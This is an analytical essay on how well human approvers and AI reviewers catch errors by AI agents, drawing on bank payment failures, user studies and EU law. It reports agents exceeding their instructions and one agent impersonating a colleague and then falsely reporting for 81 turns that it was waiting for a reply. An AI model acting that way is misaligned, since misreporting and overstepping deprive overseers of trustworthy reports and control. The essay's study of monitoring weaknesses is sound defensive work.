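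Repeated approval isn't good evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Refusing can also seem pointless. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

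Planting a bad prompt, as a bank might plant a false payment, is a better way to test whether people are reading the prompts. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the text had changed.

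The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have grown used to warnings that were nearly always false, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read least from the start.

Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89 percent). The published totals are enough to calculate how much the two reviewers' misses overlapped.

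| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the software stopped alone. The commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when errors vary in difficulty.

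Anthropic published these results while making its automated reviewer the default for individual and team plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

The automated reviewer also does worse on less obvious cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic says the reviewer is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

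### Errors that pass every visible check

Approval prompts don't reveal silent errors, in which each step looks right, the finished work appears to function, and every visible check passes without a warning. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people catch such errors when they supervise a coding agent. Participants decided whether to accept finished work rather than whether to approve each command, but in both cases a person can either stop an error or let it through.

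Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and in two it contained a silent defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

People resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for resolved ones, so asking them whether they were sure would have done little to identify the missed defects.

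Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have exposed the missed defects.

Lack of activity was not the main problem. The researchers followed each silent defect to see how far the person got:

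| What the person did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without following this route. The largest drop in numbers was between people who checked something and people who checked something relevant. An irrelevant check can pass despite a defect, just as the paperwork can match for an erroneous payment. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

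Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can help if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, the same misunderstanding may affect both the code and the tests.

People resolved 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task but only 8 percent in the hardest. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of their silent defects, and the six beginners resolved 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill at the work seems to have mattered more than experience delegating it, though these groups are very small.

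A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure. The result can't reliably show how quickly alertness fades, but it is a reason to study the question.

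Learning about their own errors may have had a more lasting effect on participants. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and they then resolved 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent in the first round. More of their checks led them to the defect, although they did not check more often. Practice could explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

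### When a clearer display makes people too confident

A web-browsing agent can leave a long record of the pages it opened and the buttons it clicked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people find errors in such a record. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people used an agent to add a pizza to a restaurant order, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The final result was wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

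In six of the aquarium cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had treated the family as nonresidents of Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Checking the arithmetic would not expose either problem, because the sums can be correct even if a price is wrong.

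In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps looked reasonable. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65 percent with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

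For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around this list and linked each item to evidence in the agent's record. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
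| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they were more confident when they missed one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not reduce the number of errors they missed. The study had only 12 people, so both the time saved and the rise in confidence are uncertain.

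The display's green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. If the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a check mark. The display made the record clearer but gave the reviewer no new evidence.

### Telling the reviewer what an action would do

A prompt can instead show what will happen if the person approves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens in a study of 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions about an agent's requests involving email, documents or purchasing.

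Half of the requests were unsafe because they would break a restriction the user had set at the start. Some did so openly, while others looked harmless unless the reviewer knew the agent's earlier steps. The study modelled deliberate attempts to mislead the agent, but a reviewer would need much the same information to catch an agent's accidental error.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
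|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The statement of consequences described, for example, what information had gone into a file and who would receive it, but not whether this broke the restriction. Volunteers had to decide that themselves, and they could open the records behind the statement.

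Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts, and the benefit of organizing them around a consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the screen may have had no effect or even a slightly harmful one.

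Volunteers also refused more legitimate requests as the screens became more informative. The signal detection model can separate this greater caution from better judgment. For the short description, the fitted threshold t is 1.38 and the difference d between safe and unsafe requests is 1.26. For the consequence screen, t is 1.07 and d is 1.77. If d had risen to 1.77 but t had stayed at 1.38, volunteers would have approved about 35 percent of unsafe requests. About two thirds of the fall in unsafe approvals from 55 to 24 percent therefore came from telling the requests apart better, and the rest came from refusing more readily. This calculation is rough because it treats all the volunteers as one reviewer.

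The consequence screen did not help in the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. The screen's short statement may leave out a step that the violation depends on.

The volunteers also had the advantage of seeing correct statements. In practice, software has to work out the consequence. In a separate test, the program that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89 percent of 120 violations. If the program misses a violation, the reviewer may see a reassuring statement instead of a warning.

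### From test tasks to everyday work

Unsafe requests were common enough in the approval-screen study that a volunteer who had seen a few requests could reasonably suspect the next one. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and they refused it much less often than volunteers with even the least informative screen refused unsafe requests. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone, but research on rare targets suggests that the volunteers would have done worse if unsafe requests had been uncommon.

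Low stakes may bias the results in the other direction. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more if the task had been important. Someone whose own files are at risk may catch more errors than a volunteer working through invented requests.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning as it worked. When they did look at its log, they skimmed it. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but neither shortcut would catch a silent defect.

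But the developers varied how closely they checked an agent's work depending on what it was for. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. An average miss rate from short laboratory tasks could therefore overstate the share of errors the second developer would miss and understate the share the first would miss.

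A better estimate would come from using Anthropic's method in people's own work over several months.

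## What bank approvals do and do not show about approving AI agents

The mistaken payments that bank staff approved suggest an argument about AI agents:

1. Trained bank staff have approved very large errors, even when two or three people had to handle the payment.
2. They did so for reasons that apply to reviewing in general, not only in banks.
3. The same reasons apply when a person approves an agent's actions.
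4. A person's approval is therefore weak protection, on its own, against an agent's errors.

The conclusion is probably right for many of today's approval prompts, but the bank cases support it less directly than they appear to.

### What the public record leaves out

Nobody can work out a miss rate from a list of famous payment errors, because the list leaves out the errors that reviewers stopped. Newspapers don't report that a checker noticed an extra zero and sent the payment back. The public knows so much about the Revlon payment because some lenders kept the money and the dispute went to trial.

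Citigroup's ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 give a rough idea of how many large errors checkers approved, but the published figures are not enough to calculate what share they missed. Suppose a second person had approved all ten. If the bank's checkers stopped another ten errors of that size, they missed half, but if they stopped 990, they missed 1 percent.

To report a miss rate, Citigroup would have to say how many errors its checkers stopped and how many of the ten near misses a second person had reviewed. It would also have to include any large errors it never recovered, since these don't count as near misses. The number stopped may be fairly easy to collect, because payment software could count each time a checker returned an entry and the maker changed the amount before resubmitting it.

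Other banks' figures would also help, but banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public data on them, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). Several former regulators and bank risk managers said near misses above $1 billion were unusual at US banks, so Citigroup may not be typical.

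Selection also distorts which causes of error appear common. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, only 5 percent of errors were hard to see, but they made up 95 percent of those that got past two reviewers. Someone who read only about the errors that got through would conclude that nearly all bank errors are subtle misunderstandings, when most may be typing slips that a colleague catches within minutes.

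The Revlon payment shows that three trained people can all approve a $900 million error, but not how often people miss errors when approving AI agents' actions. Studies that plant errors can measure that rate because researchers know how many errors there were to catch. In Anthropic's test, people caught few of them. The bank cases also show that professionals with a great deal at stake, unlike most participants in these studies, can miss errors.

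### Which causes carry over to agents

The cause of the Revlon error may apply least to AI agents. Ravi, Raj and Fratta worked on the same team and shared a false belief about their software. A programmer and a coding agent did not learn the job together, so the programmer may well know something that the agent has misunderstood. In this respect, a person could be a better check on an agent than on a close colleague.

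Other causes of failure in bank approvals apply more readily to approving AI agents. The approver usually sees the agent's finished proposal before forming their own view, nearly every proposal is harmless, and the approval prompt may not show what the action will do.

People also tend to rely on machines that are usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. These students knew the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

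The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

But students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. Automation bias is therefore a better argument against counting the person as a full second check on the machine than against using the machine.

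These were students using a simple aid while doing several things at once. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Someone who starts an agent and then answers email until a prompt appears is dividing their attention in much the same way.

### Why agents may be harder to check than payments

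An agent can produce work faster than a person can read it. If an agent takes 5,000 actions in a day and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each, the review takes almost 28 hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who are supposed to supervise agents often can't keep up with the volume of steps, plans and messages while also trying to get their own work done.

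The agent also often writes the summary that the approver reads, so if it has misunderstood the task, the summary is likely to repeat the misunderstanding. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have thought Alex was slow to answer.

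A bank's checker can go back to the customer's instruction, which the maker did not write. A person supervising an agent can likewise reread their own request, but that only shows what the agent was supposed to do. To find out what the agent did, they need a record from the software it acted on.

Copies of an agent can also all make the same error. Suppose 100 human makers each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a new form. On average, one of them will misread it. If a company instead uses 100 copies of one agent, there might be a 1 percent chance that they all misread it. The average number of errors is the same, but the copies' errors would happen together. A hundred identical errors may be easier to notice than one, but if each copy sends its approval request to a different person, nobody will see the pattern.

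Supervisors may also get worse at the job over time. Many bank checkers have entered payments themselves and know where people go wrong. If agents take over the entry work, future checkers won't get that experience. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: as a machine does more of the work, people lose the skills they need when it fails.

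### Why agents may be easier to check than payments

An agent can leave a far more detailed record than a person, because software can log every file the agent opens and every result it receives. Ravi's false belief about the PRINCIPAL field, by contrast, existed mostly in his head.

Wang and colleagues examined the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who read the records for such evidence would have had a good chance of finding it in time.

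The study has its own selection problem because it covers only failures and leaves out runs in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and corrected itself. Its annotations also came from an AI model, Claude, although the researchers compared them with human labels where they could.

People can also undo many of an agent's actions. A programmer who approves a bad edit can usually restore the earlier version of the file, while a bank can't cancel a Fedwire payment. But undoing the last step doesn't always fix the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

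Restoring an agent that has already sent money can cause a new error. Payment systems often use reference numbers to detect repeated requests. A restored agent may write its request again, and if the new request doesn't match the old one, the system could pay twice.

Finally, software can test every action an agent proposes, however many there are. This is an advantage over a human checker, who gets tired. But the tests can miss errors, and a bank can also run automatic checks on payments made by people.

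The danger is probably smaller than the bank cases suggest when an agent edits files that somebody has backed up and tested, but probably greater when an agent sends money, because its payments are just as final as the banks' and it can make many more of them.

### Whether a second person helps

Skitka also tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, using the same kind of unreliable aid. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

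On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal article on this work, reports the same conclusion.

If the two students had overlooked events independently, a pair would have missed about one in ten of the unannounced events instead of about three in ten. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a benefit of that size, but a small one could have gone undetected.

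The pairs differed somewhat from a maker and a checker because both students watched the same display at the same time, and the second never had to give a separate approval. The result is a warning about adding a colleague who sees the same machine's advice, but it doesn't show that a second person working separately and without that advice would fail.

Skitka tried other remedies in the same experiment. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Explaining automation bias to them did help. Students who received this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions and missed just as many unannounced events.

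The European Union has nevertheless written a two-person rule into the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Under *Article 14*, an organisation that uses certain systems to identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

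The word "separately" is promising because it suggests more than a second person countersigning the first one's decision. But the article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's verdict or the system's confidence in the match. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that one of the two people may be the person operating the system. An organisation could therefore comply by using a process very similar to ordinary four-eyes approval.

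Face matches are also hard for two reviewers to check. A system that searches a large database returns the faces most like the one in the photograph, so its false matches tend to look like the person in it. The second reviewer would add more by checking something other than the face, such as whether the matched person was in another city that day.

### AI models as second checkers

A company could instead have another AI model check the agent. A model doesn't get bored and can read the whole record, but it may miss the same errors as the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification "checks the code against itself, not against intent". If both models come from the same family, they also share much of their training.

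Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily prevent them from making the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right about 92 percent of the time on one set of 400 comparisons. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

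When two reviewers have the same error rate, this correlation equals d in Swain and Guttmann's formula. A second model with an 8 percent error rate would therefore repeat about 60 percent of the first model's errors (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.08). The estimate is rough because each model made only about 32 errors, and judging responses differs from approving actions.

Weaker models' errors were more independent. The correlation between a leading model's errors and those of a smaller, openly available model averaged only 0.07. But the small models were right about two thirds of the time, so a company that let one of them block an agent's actions would probably get many false alarms.

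A review by a different model did help in an experiment on finding planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 percent.

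But the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer, not just a different one. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

A company can't easily measure this overlap in its own work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that measuring shared errors usually requires knowing the right answers, which are unavailable where oversight matters most. When both models approve an action, the company sees only that they agree. Planting errors would help, as it would in a bank.

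### Loud and quiet faults

AI models also seem better at detecting failures than wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, interfered with the software tools that six models used for tasks such as trading and booking travel. Sometimes a tool returned an error message, and sometimes it returned a plausible but false result, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

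| What the tool returned | Share of trials in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The bottom row shows how often agents reported a problem when the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8 percent were probably correct by chance. For one pair of models, Kraishan also added an instruction to check after every step whether the result was as expected. The detection rate for wrong values hardly changed, from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

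The agents were checking results during their own work, so this is only indirect evidence about a separate AI reviewer. The models were also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. But the pattern is a concern for payments. If a tool reports a customer's debt as $60 million instead of $48 million, no error message appears, and an agent that trusts the tool will propose a payment that matches its records.

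### Making one agent responsible for the result

Adding AI reviewers can also fail because none of them takes charge of the whole job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both requirements, so the study tested how they balanced safety against cost.

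A single agent built the whole program, while a team split it among eight coders under a manager. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required reviewers to approve each coder's work. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

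The main problem appeared to be diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and an agent in a team was less likely to try to fix the problem when it saw that patients would be harmed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

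Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles, where the gap was between 3 and 17 points. All the models also came from one company. Still, the result is a reason to try something other than adding another reviewer of the same parts. One agent could have the job of working out what the combined actions will do and the power to stop them. That would address unclear responsibility, but that agent could still miss the same problems as the others.

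### What the law required in December 2026

The AI Act's main human oversight duties do not apply yet. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when something goes wrong, override or stop the systems, and stay aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The two-person rule for biometric matches also starts on 2 December 2027.

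The delay was partly due to the late arrival of technical standards explaining how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026.

Even when Article 14 applies, it may do little about mistaken payments. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a mistaken payment between companies may threaten none of these. The list of high-risk uses covers assessing whether a person can repay a loan, but does not appear to cover sending money.

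The article also doesn't set a maximum miss rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. Finding out how often a person presses a stop button when they should would require an experiment, because a checklist could only establish that they have one.

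A bank that lets an agent start payments must also consider its financial supervisors' general expectations about separating duties. The Basel Committee defines dual controls as involving two or more separate entities, "usually persons". A bank could argue that this wording allows an agent to enter a payment and one person to approve it. It might even allow one agent to check another, although two copies of the same model would be hard to call separate in any useful sense. A cautious bank would treat the agent's work as part of the maker's job and keep the same number of human reviewers.

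### The case for requiring a person's approval

Weak approval can still be worthwhile when an error would be very expensive. Suppose one action in 10,000 would wrongly send $50 million that the company can't recover, and a reviewer catches 14 percent of such errors, about the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Each review then saves an average of $700 (50,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × 0.14), far more than a few minutes of the reviewer's time costs. If the error would cost only $50 to reverse, each review saves an average of less than a tenth of a cent.

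As in a bank, people may also know something the software doesn't. Testing the agent in advance can't replace this knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers design agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions beforehand.

This favours requiring approval for a small number of serious actions, especially irreversible ones, rather than asking about every file. A person who sees three prompts a week can spend ten minutes on each and has more reason to think each one matters.

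The case against relying on approval is that a company may overestimate how many errors the approver will catch, as a bank may with its reviewers. The company may then give the agent access to more money or decide against a hard limit on payments. If the approver catches only one error in seven, the company could end up less safe than if it had kept the limit and never asked for approval.

Careless approvals may also affect future agents. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight can reinforce itself. If a developer trained an agent on users' clicks, a user who approved a bad action without reading it would teach the agent that the action was fine.

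### Who takes the blame

A more cynical worry is that the approver is there mainly to take the blame. After an agent deletes a customer's records, its developer can point out that the customer clicked "allow". Mitchell and colleagues argue that users currently bear almost all the responsibility for oversight, because companies tell them to check an agent's work without giving them adequate means to do so.

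Blame would be easier to defend if it made people more careful, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making some professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on how well they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. A company that adds "you are responsible for this action" to every prompt should therefore not expect it to make people much more careful.

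Approvers don't always take all the blame. After the Revlon payment, regulators fined Citigroup and ordered it to fix its controls, and The Irish Times reports that the error led to the removal of the bank's chief executive. A bank has managers, supervisors and a court record through which others can be held to account, but a freelance programmer whose agent deletes a client's files may have only a log showing that they approved the command.

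Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, offer a better basis for assigning responsibility. They studied a computational biology laboratory and concluded that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can do, see enough of its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time to matter. They argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share this responsibility with users.

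An approver who had all of these and didn't look deserves some of the blame. If the prompt hid what the command would do, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the prompt. If a manager expected the approver to get through 400 prompts a day, the manager deserves some too.

Planted errors could make such judgments fairer. If a company shows the same prompt to 20 other trained employees and 17 of them approve it, the original approver was probably no more careless than their colleagues. Disciplining that person would not change the prompt, and most of the staff would still approve it.
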